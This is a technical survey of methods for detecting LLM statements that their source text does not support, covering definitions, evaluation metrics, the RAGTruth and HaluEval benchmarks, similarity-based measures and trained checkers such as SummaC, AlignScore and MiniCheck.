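# Detecting statements that a source text does not support: similarity, trained checkers and uncertainty

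## What it means for a statement to be unsupported by its source

A large language model is a program that continues text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. People often use one to work from an existing text, called the source. For example, a user may paste in a report and ask for a summary. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a user asks a question, and the system fetches passages from a collection and places them in the model's input for it to answer from. Readers expect the output to be based on the source, but the model sometimes writes something that the source contradicts or does not contain. Such a sentence tends to read as smoothly as the rest, so a reader who does not check the source has little reason to doubt it. Researchers have tried to detect these sentences automatically since about 2019, at first in news summaries and later in RAG answers.

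Researchers usually call these statements hallucinations, but the word has several meanings. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) explain that in early language processing work it meant unfaithfulness to a given source, and that it later came to include factual errors, failures to follow instructions and faulty logic. They would reserve it for wrong answers that a model gives confidently, a definition they found in only 35% of the papers they audited. The early sense is the useful one for a detector that compares an output with a source. In that sense, a hallucination is any unsupported statement, regardless of whether it sounds confident or is true.

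### The task

A detector is any procedure that produces a score or label for how likely an output is to be unsupported by its source. Its inputs are the source, the question if there was one, and the output. *RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses these three inputs and leaves the question empty for summaries. The model that wrote the output is called the generator.

Detectors differ in the unit of text they score. Yu and colleagues break an answer into single claims, label each one, and flag the whole answer if any claim fails. Kovács and Recski (2025), in *LettuceDetect*, score every token of the answer and join neighbouring tokens that score above 0.5 into a span. The choice of unit affects how common unsupported content appears. Bouke (2026), in *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content*, drew a test sample of 600 responses, half of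 which contained an unsupported statement. Of the 4,191 sentences in that sample, 534 (13%) were unsupported. If a detector only flagged whole responses, a reviewer would have to read many supported sentences to find the unsupported ones.

An invented example keeps the main cases apart. The source is a news item of two sentences: "A ferry left Oslo on Monday carrying 95 passengers and 5 crew. All 100 people on board fell ill." A model produces three outputs from it:

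1. "Everyone aboard the ferry became sick."
2. "All 100 passengers on board fell ill."
3. "The ferry had left Oslo, the capital of Norway."

Output 1 shares few words with the source, yet the source supports it. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020), the first large human study of the problem, set the rule that paraphrase and plain inference count as support. Output 2 is wrong by one word, because there were 95 passengers and the figure of 100 includes the crew. A checker that used only the second sentence of the source could easily miss this error, because the passenger count is in the first. Output 3 is half supported. The departure from Oslo is in the source, but the remark about Norway comes from the generator's training data and is unsupported even though it is true.

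### Faithful and true are different things

An output is faithful if it agrees with the source and factual if it agrees with the world. Surveys such as *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) therefore list faithfulness hallucinations and factuality hallucinations as separate kinds. An output can be faithful but false or, like Output 3, unfaithful but true. For example, "The ferry left Oslo" is faithful but false if the news item got the port wrong and the ferry really sailed from Bergen.

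Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, write the difference down exactly. Let R be the reference text and c a claim in the answer. R ⊨ c means that R gives sufficient evidence for c, and R ⊨ ¬c means that R contradicts c. Then

- the answer fails on faithfulness if it has some claim c with R ⊭ c;
- the answer fails on factual correctness if it has some claim c with R ⊨ ¬c, or some specific factual claim that is false.

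An answer can fail the test of faithfulness more easily than the test of factual correctness, because a source can fail to support a claim without contradicting it. Suppose a correct source says only that a ferry left Oslo. The answer "The ferry left Oslo" passes both tests, while "The ferry left Stockholm" and "The ferry left Oslo, the capital of Sweden" fail both. "The ferry left Oslo, the capital of Norway" is factually correct but unfaithful, because the source doesn't mention that Oslo is the capital. When the source is correct, the two tests give different results only for true additions like this one.

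Researchers have given two reasons for counting a true statement as an error when its source does not support it. The first is that generators are unreliable when they add details from memory. Maynez and colleagues found that over 90% of the additions in their machine-written summaries were false, though they still held that a summary may draw on background knowledge if the result is factual. Their systems date from 2020 or earlier, and this reason weakens as generators become more accurate. The second reason is that in many uses the source is the authority. Yu and colleagues imagine a user who asks whether a subscription plan includes priority email support. The answer varies between plans and changes over time, so a model cannot reliably answer from memory, and an auditor can check a claim only against the documents on file. This reason holds however accurate generators become. Valjakka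 and colleagues object to the faithfulness test for general-knowledge quizzes but accept that it is often the right target for RAG and summaries.

### Contradictions and additions

Maynez and colleagues also split unsupported statements into two types, and most later work has kept their terms. An intrinsic hallucination misrepresents material from the source, as output 2 does with "100" and "passengers". An extrinsic hallucination adds material that the source lacks, as output 3 does with Norway.

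In the study, three annotators checked one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles, written by four systems and by BBC journalists. They found content that the article did not support in 73% to 79% of the machine summaries, depending on the system, and in 77% of the journalists' sentences. The journalists' sentences introduced the articles and often carried facts that the rest of the text did not repeat. The journalists did no better than the systems on additions, but they made fewer intrinsic errors, which misstate what the source does contain. These errors appeared in 7.4% of the journalists' sentences and 17% to 20% of the systems' summaries. The two categories are worth keeping separate because additions depend partly on the kind of text being written, while intrinsic errors are much harder to excuse.

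The meanings of "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" errors have shifted from paper to paper, so "contradiction" and "addition" are safer terms. Maynez and colleagues sort errors by where the material came from. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, call an error intrinsic if it is inconsistent with the source and extrinsic if it cannot be verified from the source. The two methods usually give the same result. Kovács and Recski use "intrinsic" for errors that arise from the model's own knowledge and "extrinsic" for any failure to stay grounded in the context, so under their definitions the remark about Norway could be either.

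### Entailment

The older term for support in language processing is entailment. One text entails another if a typical person who read the first would conclude that the second is most likely true. This is looser than logical proof, and one text can entail another without being entailed by it. The ferry item entails output 1, but the reverse is not true, because nobody could infer Monday or the five crew from output 1.

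Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of predicting this relation between two texts, a premise and a hypothesis. The possible labels are entailment, contradiction, and neutral for everything else. With the ferry item as the premise, output 1 is entailment, output 2 is contradiction and output 3 is neutral. A detector built on NLI treats a statement as supported only if the label is entailment. Output 3 is half entailed, but the whole sentence gets a single label, which is one reason to split sentences into claims before checking them.

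Models learn the task from large collections of labelled pairs. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (2015) introduced one of the first, the Stanford corpus, with 570,000 pairs. According to *Lost in Inference* (2024), crowd workers read a picture's caption and wrote hypotheses to fit each of the three labels. A successor, MultiNLI, took its premises from nine sources of written and spoken English. Annotators sometimes disagree about which label is right. For one hypothesis in the Stanford corpus, about a happy woman in a fairy costume holding an umbrella, three annotators chose neutral, one chose entailment and one chose contradiction.

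### Measuring a detector

Suppose 20 of 100 responses contain an unsupported statement, and a detector flags 25 responses, 15 of them correctly. Its recall is the share of those 20 responses that it flags, 15/20 or 0.75. Its precision is the share of its flags that are correct, 15/25 or 0.60. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is 0.67 here. The false positive rate is the share of the other 80 responses that it flags, 10/80 or 0.125.

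F1 needs careful interpretation because it depends on how common errors are. A rule that flags every response has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the error rate. This useless rule scores an F1 of 0.81 on a task where 69% of responses contain errors, and 0.45 on another where 29% do. Both tasks come from the same well-known corpus.

All four measures also require a threshold, a score above which the detector raises a flag. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not. It is the probability that a randomly chosen unsupported item gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen supported one. Suppose three unsupported sentences score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and four supported ones score 0.7, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. The sentence at 0.9 outranks all four supported ones, the one at 0.6 outranks three, and the one at 0.3 outranks two. Nine of the 12 pairs are therefore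 in the right order, and the AUROC is 0.75. Chance gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Bouke prefers this measure because the proportion of unsupported items does not affect it, but notes that anyone who deploys a detector must still choose a threshold.

### RAGTruth

Most comparisons between detectors rest on one corpus. Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAGTruth*, gave 2,965 inputs to six models and collected 17,790 responses. The inputs cover three tasks:

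- question answering: 989 everyday questions, each with three retrieved passages;
- data-to-text writing: 1,033 records of restaurants and nightlife businesses, with a few customer reviews, for the model to turn into a description;
- summarisation: 943 news articles.

Two annotators marked the unsupported words in each response, and a third reviewed the cases where they differed considerably. The first two agreed on 91.8% of responses and 78.8% of spans, though later re-annotators found many errors they had missed. Most users of the corpus count a response as bad if it has at least one marked span, which makes 43% of the responses bad.

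Each span has one of four types, depending on whether it contradicts the source or adds to it, and whether the error is evident or subtle. An evident conflict plainly contradicts the source, as when injured people travel mostly by road in the article but are airlifted in the response. In a subtle conflict, a changed word shifts the meaning, as when "disparaging" trademarks become "disqualified" ones. Evident baseless information is an unfounded detail, such as a delivery service at a restaurant whose record mentions only takeaway. Subtle baseless information is an inference or embellishment, such as "cooked onions" where the recipe mentions only onions. Additions far outnumber conflicts, especially in question answering.

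Two of the annotation rules affect every score computed on the corpus. Niu and colleagues count an addition as an error even if it may be true, and give it an extra mark. This mark appears on 13.5% of all spans and 29% of those in question answering, so a detector that looked for falsehood instead of lack of support would lose points there. Under the second rule, a model makes an error if it reads an empty field in a business record as a "no". This accounts for 209 of the 354 spans marked in GPT-4's business descriptions, so GPT-4 would have scored much better under a more lenient rule.

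Error rates in the corpus vary widely by model and task. In question answering, they range from 4.4% of responses for GPT-4 to 51.2% for Llama-2-7B, according to *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Shen, 2026). For Llama-2-7B, *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports 86% in data-to-text writing and 46% in summarisation. A detector can therefore improve its pooled score over all three tasks just by recognising which task a response comes from.

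The responses in the corpus come from GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Mistral-7B and three sizes of Llama 2. These models date from 2023, and none is close to what people use at the end of 2026. Researchers still use the corpus because they lack a substitute. *CORTEX* (2026) describes it as the only known public RAG benchmark with human annotations detailed enough to test a detector token by token. *LUMINA* (2025) uses a test set extended with responses from Llama-3-8B. *LEMON* (2026) adds responses from three newer small models, but another language model, Qwen2.5-32B, labelled those responses.

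### Four views of where to look

Researchers disagree about how to detect unsupported statements. Some expect supported text to resemble its source, so they measure shared words or similar meaning and flag text that scores low. Others consider resemblance too crude and think a checker must be trained on labelled examples, such as NLI pairs or the annotations in RAGTruth. A third group examines the generator instead of the source. They expect a model to be uncertain when it fabricates, and they measure that uncertainty through its word probabilities, disagreement between repeated answers or its internal activity. Others think a general language model is already capable enough to check support, so they give it the source and the output and ask whether one supports the other. A model used this way is called an LLM judge.

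## The view that supported text resembles its source

Some people look for unsupported text by checking how closely it resembles the source. They reason that a model working from a document reuses its words, or at least its meaning, while a model that makes something up has to bring in material from elsewhere. So they expect statements that are less similar to the source to be wrong more often.

Measuring similarity requires only the source and the output, so it works on text from any generator, including one whose internals only its developer can inspect. It needs no training on labelled errors, though someone still has to label a few cases to choose a threshold. It also takes little computation. Faujdar and Kadvani (2026), in *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?*, timed several detectors on an ordinary laptop. Word overlap processed about 900 answers a second and two small neural measures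 of similarity about 60, while an NLI model processed four.

### Word overlap

The usual measure of shared words is ROUGE, which researchers devised to grade summaries against human-written ones. To use it as a detector, one puts the source where the human summary used to be. The simplest version that suits the purpose is ROUGE-1 precision:

precision = output words that also occur in the source / all output words

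Other versions count the pairs of neighbouring words that both texts share (ROUGE-2) or measure the longest sequence of words that both contain in the same order, with gaps allowed (ROUGE-L). The ferry item from the previous section illustrates these measures. Its source was "A ferry left Oslo on Monday carrying 95 passengers and 5 crew. All 100 people on board fell ill."

| Output | Correct verdict | Single words | Word pairs |
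|---|---|---|---|
| "Everyone aboard the ferry became sick." | supported | 1/6 | 0/5 |
| "All 100 passengers on board fell ill." | contradicted | 7/7 | 4/6 |
| "The ferry had left Oslo, the capital of Norway." | half unsupported | 3/9 | 1/8 |

A detector that flags low overlap would flag the supported sentence first and the contradicted one last, which is the wrong order. Counting word pairs lowers the contradicted sentence's score a little, because "100 passengers" never occurs in the source, but doesn't change the order.

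Many papers report F1 instead of precision, which is a poor choice for this task because F1 depends largely on the answer's length. F1 combines precision with recall, the share of the source's words that the output repeats, and a short answer cannot repeat much of a long source. If an answer of m words comes entirely from a source of n words, its precision is 1, its recall is m/n, and its F1 is 2m/(m + n). With an 80-word source, a two-word answer scores 0.05 and a ten-word answer scores 0.22, although every word of both comes from the source.

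*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) collects failures of this kind from question answering, where answers are compared with a reference answer instead of a source. One model was asked how many episodes a season of *Grey's Anatomy* had and replied "23 episodes", when the reference was "24 episodes". Half the words match, so the ROUGE-L F1 is 0.5. Another model was asked when *Pride and Prejudice* was written and replied with a full sentence that named Jane Austen and gave the right year. The reference was just "1813", so the F1 is only 0.15. The study follows earlier work in treating any score below 0.3 as wrong, which means the correct date is rejected while the incorrect episode count is accepted.

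### Similarity of meaning

BERTScore tries to repair the trouble with synonyms. A language model turns every word of both texts into a vector, a list of numbers that depends on the word and on its neighbours. Words used in similar ways get vectors that point in similar directions, and the cosine of the angle between two vectors measures this: 1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated ones. Let o₁ … oₘ be the vectors of the output's words and s₁ … sₙ those of the source's. Then

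- P = (1/m) Σⱼ maxᵢ cos(oⱼ, sᵢ)
- R = (1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(oⱼ, sᵢ)
- F = 2PR / (P + R)

The matching is greedy, so each word is paired with its best match regardless of how the other words are paired. In the ferry example, "sick" can now match "ill" and "everyone" can match "people", which raises the supported sentence's score. The contradicted sentence's score barely drops, since "100" and "passengers" each have a near-perfect match somewhere in the source, and the formula doesn't check that those two matches belong together. Averaging makes this worse. If one word out of seven matched at only 0.6 and the rest matched perfectly, P would still be 0.94.

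BERTScore is more complex than ROUGE but does not clearly work better. *The Illusion of Progress* compared several measures with an LLM judge's verdicts on whether answers matched the reference. BERTScore reached an AUROC of 0.77 on answers from a Llama model and 0.73 on answers from a Mistral model, while ROUGE reached 0.88 and 0.83.

The third measure represents each sentence or passage as a single vector, called an embedding, and computes the cosine between the output's embedding and the source's. The embedding of a long document blends all its topics, so even a faithful sentence about one detail may have a low cosine with it. Most users therefore split the source into sentences or passages, compare the output with each, and keep the highest cosine. This works when one passage contains all the evidence, but it works badly for the contradicted ferry sentence, because the closest source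 sentence lacks the passenger count.

Cosine similarity also has a limit that no better embedding model could remove. It is symmetric, meaning the similarity of A to B equals that of B to A, whereas entailment can hold in only one direction. Cosine similarity therefore cannot be used to distinguish a statement that leaves out a detail of its source from one that adds a detail.

### Unsupported claims do drift

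There is still good evidence of a useful statistical tendency for supported text to resemble its source. Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello (2026), in *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search*, studied Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as a search system that answers questions with claims citing YouTube videos. They collected 11,943 claims, each paired with its cited video, on medical, economic and general questions. Three LLM judges from different companies read each video's transcript, title and description and decided whether the text supported the claim. The share of claims judged unsupported ranged from 3.7% to 18.7%, depending on the judge and the subject.

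Afterwards the researchers measured how closely each claim matched its source. Noun overlap was the share of the claim's noun phrases that appeared word for word in the video's text, allowing for changes such as singular to plural. Transcript similarity was the highest cosine between the claim's embedding and that of any 300-word stretch of the transcript. The judges saw neither number. A logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of an error change with one property while the others stay fixed, showed the same pattern for all nine combinations of subject and judge. The odds that a claim was unsupported were between a twentieth and a fifth as high when all its noun phrases came from the source as when none did. The odds fell by 19% to 69% with each 0.1 increase in transcript similarity. Each measure added predictive information to the other, and error rates were highest where both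 were low.

Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello present this as a correlation, not a detector, and say the measures account for only a modest part of the variation. The labels also deserve some caution because the judges read only text, though they agreed with human annotators on 80% to 95% of the claims that people checked. When one judge was also given the video for 997 of the pairs, about 125 claims moved from unsupported to supported. A claim about something shown only on screen would have had both low transcript similarity and an "unsupported" label because the transcript didn't mention it.

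The type of error probably explains much of the result. Two of the three judges mostly found specific details that the video did not contain, and the third mostly found exaggeration. Outright contradictions made up at most 19% of the errors for any combination of judge and subject. Added details tend to introduce new words, while a contradiction can use only the source's own words, as with the 100 passengers.

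A more elaborate version of the idea looks at how a text moves from one sentence to the next. Kersting, Castelli and colleagues (2026), in *Text Corpora as Concept Fields*, embed every sentence of a large corpus and store the step from its vector to the vector of the following sentence. For a new pair of sentences they take the actual step D, find stored sentences near the first one, and compute the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the steps that follow them. The risk score is

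ζ = (1/k) Σᵢ |Dᵢ − μᵢ| / σᵢ

summed over the k coordinates where the new step differs most from the usual one. They tried it on the 2016 edition of the US Code of Federal Regulations. A large model wrote 1,000 questions from the regulations, a weaker model answered them from memory, and the large model graded the answers. The mean ζ rose from 1.23 for supported answers to 1.58 for contradicted ones. The drift is there again, this time in contradictions, though a 29% difference between group averages leaves room for a great deal of overlap between individual answers.

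### A benchmark where the signal runs backwards

Much of the evidence against resemblance comes from *HaluEval* (2023), a dataset for which Li, Cheng and colleagues produced 10,000 wrong outputs each for question answering, dialogue and news summaries. For question answering, they gave ChatGPT a passage, a question and the right answer, and told it to write a plausible but false answer. The instructions listed ways to do so, such as contradicting the passage or misreading the question. In the example they supplied, "U.S. Highway 60" becomes "U.S. Highway 70". ChatGPT wrote two wrong answers for each question and picked the more convincing one for the dataset.

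Faujdar and Kadvani tested lightweight detectors on 2,000 items from each task, after setting thresholds on 1,000 others. They noticed that these planted errors tended to resemble the source more than the correct answers did, so they reversed the usual rule and treated high resemblance as a sign of error. The AUROCs for the three resemblance measures below depend on that reversal.

| Detector | Question answering | Dialogue | Summaries |
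|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L, reversed | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| BERTScore, reversed | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| Embedding similarity, reversed | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| NLI model | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.57 |

Reversing a score changes its AUROC from x to 1 − x. Someone who followed the resemblance view as its supporters state it would have flagged the answers least like the source and gotten an AUROC of about 0.18 with ROUGE-L on question answering and 0.26 with embeddings, far worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

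Faujdar and Kadvani attribute the reversal to ChatGPT's instructions, which asked for errors that stay on topic. Length is a likely second cause. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) excludes HaluEval from its tests because the right answers are 11.6 tokens shorter on average, so always choosing the shorter answer scores 95.9 out of 100. People wrote the right answers and ChatGPT wrote the wrong ones, and a classifier given only which words an answer contains, without the source or the question, separates them with an AUROC of 0.966. Faujdar and Kadvani used the F1 version of ROUGE-L, which rises with the length of the answer, so their 0.82 may have little to do with whether the source supports the answer.

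The results on summaries are weak for other reasons. The planted errors are small edits in long, mostly faithful texts, so any average mostly reflects the faithful part. BERTScore and the embedding model also processed only the beginning of each article, but ROUGE-L processed all of it and still reached only 0.56.

### Sinha's experiment

The sharpest attack on resemblance is by Sinha (2025), in *The Semantic Illusion*, who asked how many supported answers a detector must wrongly flag in order to catch 95% of the unsupported ones. Sinha gave each response three scores, with higher values meaning more risk:

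- **Embedding distance:** one minus the cosine between the response and the closest retrieved document.
- **Entailment:** an NLI model's probability that a document entails a sentence, taking the best document for each sentence and then the worst sentence. The score is one minus this probability.
- **Word grounding:** the share of the response's content words that have no source word with a similarity of at least 0.3.

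A combined score averages the three. To set the threshold, Sinha used split conformal calibration, a procedure that fixes recall in advance without any assumption about how the scores are distributed. It goes like this:

1. Collect n responses known to be unsupported and compute the score of each.
2. Sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. Choose a tolerable miss rate α, and take as the threshold the score in position (n + 1)α, rounded up.
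4. Flag every new response that scores at or above the threshold.

Suppose there are 19 calibration responses and α is 0.10. Position 20 × 0.10 = 2 makes the second-lowest score the threshold. If a new unsupported response is of the same kind as the other 19, it is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the joint ranking. It escapes only from the lowest two, so the chance of a miss is 2/20, or 10%. (When (n + 1)α is not a whole number, rounding up lets the miss rate slightly exceed α. With Sinha's sample sizes the excess is under a tenth of a percentage point.)

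The guarantee covers unsupported responses only. A worthless score satisfies it too, by flagging nearly everything, so the false positive rate is where a bad score shows. With α at 0.05, the combined score gave these results:

| Test set | Origin of the errors | Recall | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | answers swapped in from other questions | 95.8% | 0% |
| HaluEval | ChatGPT, told to write plausible errors | 94.5% | 100% |
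| RAGTruth (300 responses) | ordinary output of six models | 94.5% | 87.7% |
| WikiBio (238 biographies) | ordinary output of GPT-3 | 96.5% | 50% |

On the swapped answers, the two groups did not overlap. The unsupported answers averaged 0.49 and the supported ones 0.11. On HaluEval, the averages were 0.33 and 0.30. Each of the three scores, used alone, flagged 98% to 100% of HaluEval's supported answers, and a much larger embedding model from OpenAI flagged them all. GPT-4o-mini, prompted as a judge on 200 items, wrongly flagged 7%.

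Sinha concludes that responses with real errors stay close in meaning to their source but get the facts wrong, and that comparing embeddings cannot reveal the difference. Sinha also argues that training chat models on human feedback makes their errors more plausible, so resemblance to the source will become a less reliable sign of support as models improve.

HaluEval cannot support that argument, because ChatGPT was given the right answer and told to write a convincing false one. The dataset does contain 5,000 ordinary ChatGPT responses that people labelled, but Sinha used the part with paired right and wrong answers. The contrast between 0% and 100% therefore compares two artificial sets, one with errors that drift off the subject and one with errors selected for staying on it. The comparison with GPT-3's biographies fails for the same reason, since the instructions differ as well as the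 model. That comparison is also small, because about 92% of the biographies contained errors. Only around 19 had none, so the 50% is based on roughly ten false alarms.

### High recall and the hardest errors

A good score can still have a false positive rate of 100% at 95% recall. If 90 of 100 unsupported answers score above every supported answer and the other ten score below every supported answer, the AUROC is 0.90. Catching 95 of the 100 requires a threshold low enough to include five of those ten, and that threshold also flags every supported answer. On HaluEval, Sinha's threshold was the 32nd lowest of 629 scores, so a few dozen difficult errors determined the result.

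Sinha posted the paper on 17 December 2025 and replaced it the next day. The revised version gives AUROCs on HaluEval of 0.81 for NLI, 0.72 for embeddings and 0.65 for word overlap. Those scores plainly carry information, even though they fail at 95% recall. The revision omits some of what the first version reported, including the results for RAGTruth and WikiBio and the judge's recall, which was only 67%. The judge's 7% and the embeddings' 100% were therefore measured at different levels of recall. In the first version, Sinha estimates that the resemblance score would still flag about 78% of supported answers at 67% recall, so the judge is still much better on this fairer comparison.

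Sinha's AUROC of 0.72 for the embeddings may well be evidence that on HaluEval, resemblance to the source is a sign of error. Sinha's combined score flagged 90% of the supported answers and 81% of the unsupported ones, whereas a score unrelated to support would flag equal shares of each. The answers closest to their sources must have included a disproportionate share of the planted errors, as Faujdar and Kadvani found. Their reversed embedding score had an AUROC of 0.74, close to Sinha's 0.72. Sinha's account of whether higher scores indicate support or error is also inconsistent. In the first version of the paper, Sinha calls WikiBio the reverse of HaluEval but reports higher average risk for the unsupported texts in both.

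The RAGTruth result, missing from the revision, is the most serious evidence against resemblance, because those errors arose in ordinary use. At 94.5% recall, Sinha's score flagged 87.7% of supported responses, while a score with no information would flag 94.5%. The rate was between 85% and 90% for every family of models and all three tasks. This is hard to reconcile with the clear drift in the video audit, but the two studies measured different things. Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello looked for a tendency across thousands of single claims, while Sinha required the score to catch almost every error. Sinha also embedded each response as a whole, so one invented phrase in a long summary could barely change the score.

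## The view that a checker must be trained to judge support

Similarity measures accept the sentence "All 100 passengers on board fell ill" because every word of it is in the source, even though the words are combined wrongly. People who train checkers start from cases like this. Whether a text supports a claim depends on which number belongs to which noun, who did what to whom, and what a "not" applies to. No simple formula covers all of that, but a model can learn to judge support from examples that people have labeled.

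Proponents of trained checkers also argue that the model can be small. A generator needs broad knowledge to answer questions, whereas a checker is given the evidence and only has to compare two texts. In *MiniCheck*, Tang, Laban and Durrett (2024) add cost as a reason. A biography of 110 to 150 words contains 26 to 41 separate facts, so checking each one against five documents takes 130 to 205 comparisons, and making that many calls to a large model becomes expensive.

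Trained checkers come in two main designs. A claim-and-document checker takes a source and one claim and returns a single score. A span detector takes a source and a whole output and marks the unsupported words.

### From sentence pairs to documents

Off-the-shelf NLI models do badly at checking claims against long sources. The premises in the best-known NLI corpora are short, often a single sentence, while a news article has perhaps forty sentences, most of them irrelevant to any one claim. A model trained only on short premises hasn't learned to find the relevant sentences or combine them. Length was also a hard limit for years, because many checkers build on BERT, an encoder that accepts at most 512 tokens. An encoder processes a whole text at once and returns a vector for each token instead of generating text.

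SummaC, which Laban and colleagues published in 2022, keeps the NLI model but gives it only the short pairs it can handle. It splits the source into M sentences and the output into N, and the NLI model computes an entailment probability eᵢⱼ for every pair of source sentence i and output sentence j. Then

score = (1/N) Σⱼ maxᵢ eᵢⱼ

Each output sentence keeps its best match in the source, and the mean of these maxima is the score of the whole output. With invented probabilities, a three-sentence summary of the ferry item might come out like this:

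| | "The ferry left Oslo on Monday." | "Everyone on board became sick." | "All 100 passengers fell ill." |
|---|---|---|---|
| First source sentence | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Second source sentence | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Maximum | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.85 |

The score is 0.93. The formula has the same form as BERTScore's precision, with sentences in place of words and entailment in place of cosine, and averaging weakens it in the same way. Even if the NLI model had detected the error and given that sentence 0.10, the summary would score 0.68. A second version of SummaC replaces the maximum with a small trained layer that uses all the probabilities in a column.

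AlignScore, by Zha and colleagues (2023), changes the training instead. Many existing datasets test roughly the same thing, whether the information in text b is present in text a, so AlignScore recasts seven tasks in that form: NLI, fact verification, paraphrase, semantic similarity, question answering, retrieval and summarisation. For instance, a question and its answer become a statement that the passage should support. Depending on the dataset, the labels are yes or no, the three NLI labels, or a number, so the model has a separate output layer for each kind. This gave 4.7 million training examples for a model of 355 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). To check an output, AlignScore cuts the source into chunks of about 350 tokens, scores each output sentence against every chunk, and again takes the maximum and then the mean.

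### Scoring against pieces or against the whole source

Cutting up the source can cause errors in both directions. The second source sentence, "All 100 people on board fell ill", comes close to entailing the earlier claim "All 100 passengers on board fell ill", since most people on a ferry are passengers. The sentence with the real passenger count gets a low score because it doesn't mention illness. Taking the maximum discards that score, so the checker accepts a false claim. This can happen whenever a checker takes the maximum over pieces, because one favourable piece outweighs any number of pieces that conflict with the claim.

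The checker makes the opposite error with the true claim "All 95 passengers fell ill." A reader can infer the claim from the two sentences together, but neither entails it alone. The claim therefore scores low against each sentence, and the checker flags it as unsupported.

Larger chunks help, and one of AlignScore's would easily hold both ferry sentences. But two facts that are pages apart would still fall in different chunks. Tang and colleagues face the same choice when a claim comes with several documents. They score the claim against each document and accept it if any one of them supports it, which assumes that one document is always enough. They suggest joining the documents when a claim needs more than one, though none of their datasets required that.

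Scoring against the full source avoids these errors if the model can take in that much text and has learned to use it. The first condition is now easy to meet. ModernBERT, a 2024 successor to BERT, accepts 8,192 tokens, and Kovács and Recski found that the longest example in RAGTruth has 2,632. Whether a model has learned to use the full source depends on its training data.

### Training data that requires two sentences

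Tang and colleagues built their data to force a model to combine evidence. In one of their two procedures they start from a claim and have language models write the documents:

1. GPT-3.5 splits the claim into separate facts.
2. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only in combination.
3. GPT-4 writes a document that mentions all these sentences in its own words. This document supports the claim.
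4. GPT-4 writes another document with one of the sentences left out. If a check by GPT-4 confirms that the remaining material no longer supports the fact, this document becomes a negative example.
5. Merging different subsets of the facts gives shorter claims, which are paired with the same documents.

The ferry item is such a pair. Together, "95 passengers and 5 crew" and "all 100 people on board fell ill" support "all 95 passengers fell ill", but deleting either one removes the support.

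The other procedure starts from documents that people wrote, so that the training texts look more like real ones. GPT-4 summarises a third of a document in one sentence, and a model splits that sentence into facts, as in the first procedure. The researchers then delete the document's sentences one at a time, and after each deletion GPT-4 checks which facts the remaining text still supports. Other parts of the document serve as harder evidence, since they may support the summary indirectly.

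Both procedures change the evidence but keep the claim, so the same claim can be supported in one example and unsupported in another. A model therefore can't learn to recognise errors from the wording of the claim alone, as a classifier could in HaluEval. However, nearly all the negatives they produce are claims whose evidence is missing. Contradictions come mostly from ANLI, an NLI corpus built to fool earlier models, from which Tang and colleagues added 21,000 examples to their own 14,000.

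To test the result, they assembled LLM-AggreFact from ten datasets in which people had labelled claims as supported or unsupported by a document. Most of the claims come from language models, and nobody planted errors in them. The measure is balanced accuracy, the mean of two rates: the share of supported claims that a checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims that it catches. Giving every claim the same verdict scores 50. These were some of the results in 2024:

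| Checker | Parameters | Training examples | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-NLI-Mixed (plain NLI) | 11 billion | 1.7 million | 61.0 |
| SummaC, trained layer | 60 million | 381,000 | 62.1 |
| SummaC, maximum and mean | 60 million | 371,000 | 67.9 |
| AlignScore | 355 million | 4.7 million | 70.4 |
| AlignScore with MiniCheck's data | 355 million | 14,000 more | 72.7 |
| MiniCheck-FT5 | 770 million | 35,000 | 74.7 |
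| GPT-4, prompted | undisclosed | none for this task | 75.3 |

The fifth row is the most informative because it isolates the effect of the training data. The model is still AlignScore, and adding 14,000 synthetic examples to 4.7 million others raised its score by 2.3 points. Model size did not determine the ranking, since the largest trained model came last. MiniCheck-FT5 scored nearly as well as GPT-4, and checking the 13,000 test claims cost $0.24 with MiniCheck-FT5 and $107 with GPT-4.

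### LLM-AggreFact in 2026

RAGTruth has since become the benchmark's eleventh dataset, which brings the test set to 29,320 claims. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) reports that the best published average on 15 November 2026 was 79.5, by nimble-v4-max, a 27-billion-parameter model from Bespoke Labs. Models from Cloudflare, Perplexity, TypeSafe and Liquid AI scored within a point of it.

All five are "decision models", a type that companies began to release in 2026, which answer a closed question with a probability instead of writing text. They are hard to count as evidence for the trained view because, although they are specialised classifiers, as the view recommends, they handle yes-or-no questions of every kind, which makes them closer to a general judge.

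The order at the top means little. Hobbs and Hinson sell a checker that combines the verdicts of three commercial models. It scored 79.51, with a 95% interval of 78.47 to 80.53, which includes the scores of the other five. The benchmark adds to the noise by giving each dataset equal weight, although RAGTruth supplies 16,371 claims and a set of news summaries called AggreFact-CNN has only 57 unsupported ones. Changing six verdicts among those 57 would move the overall average by about half a point.

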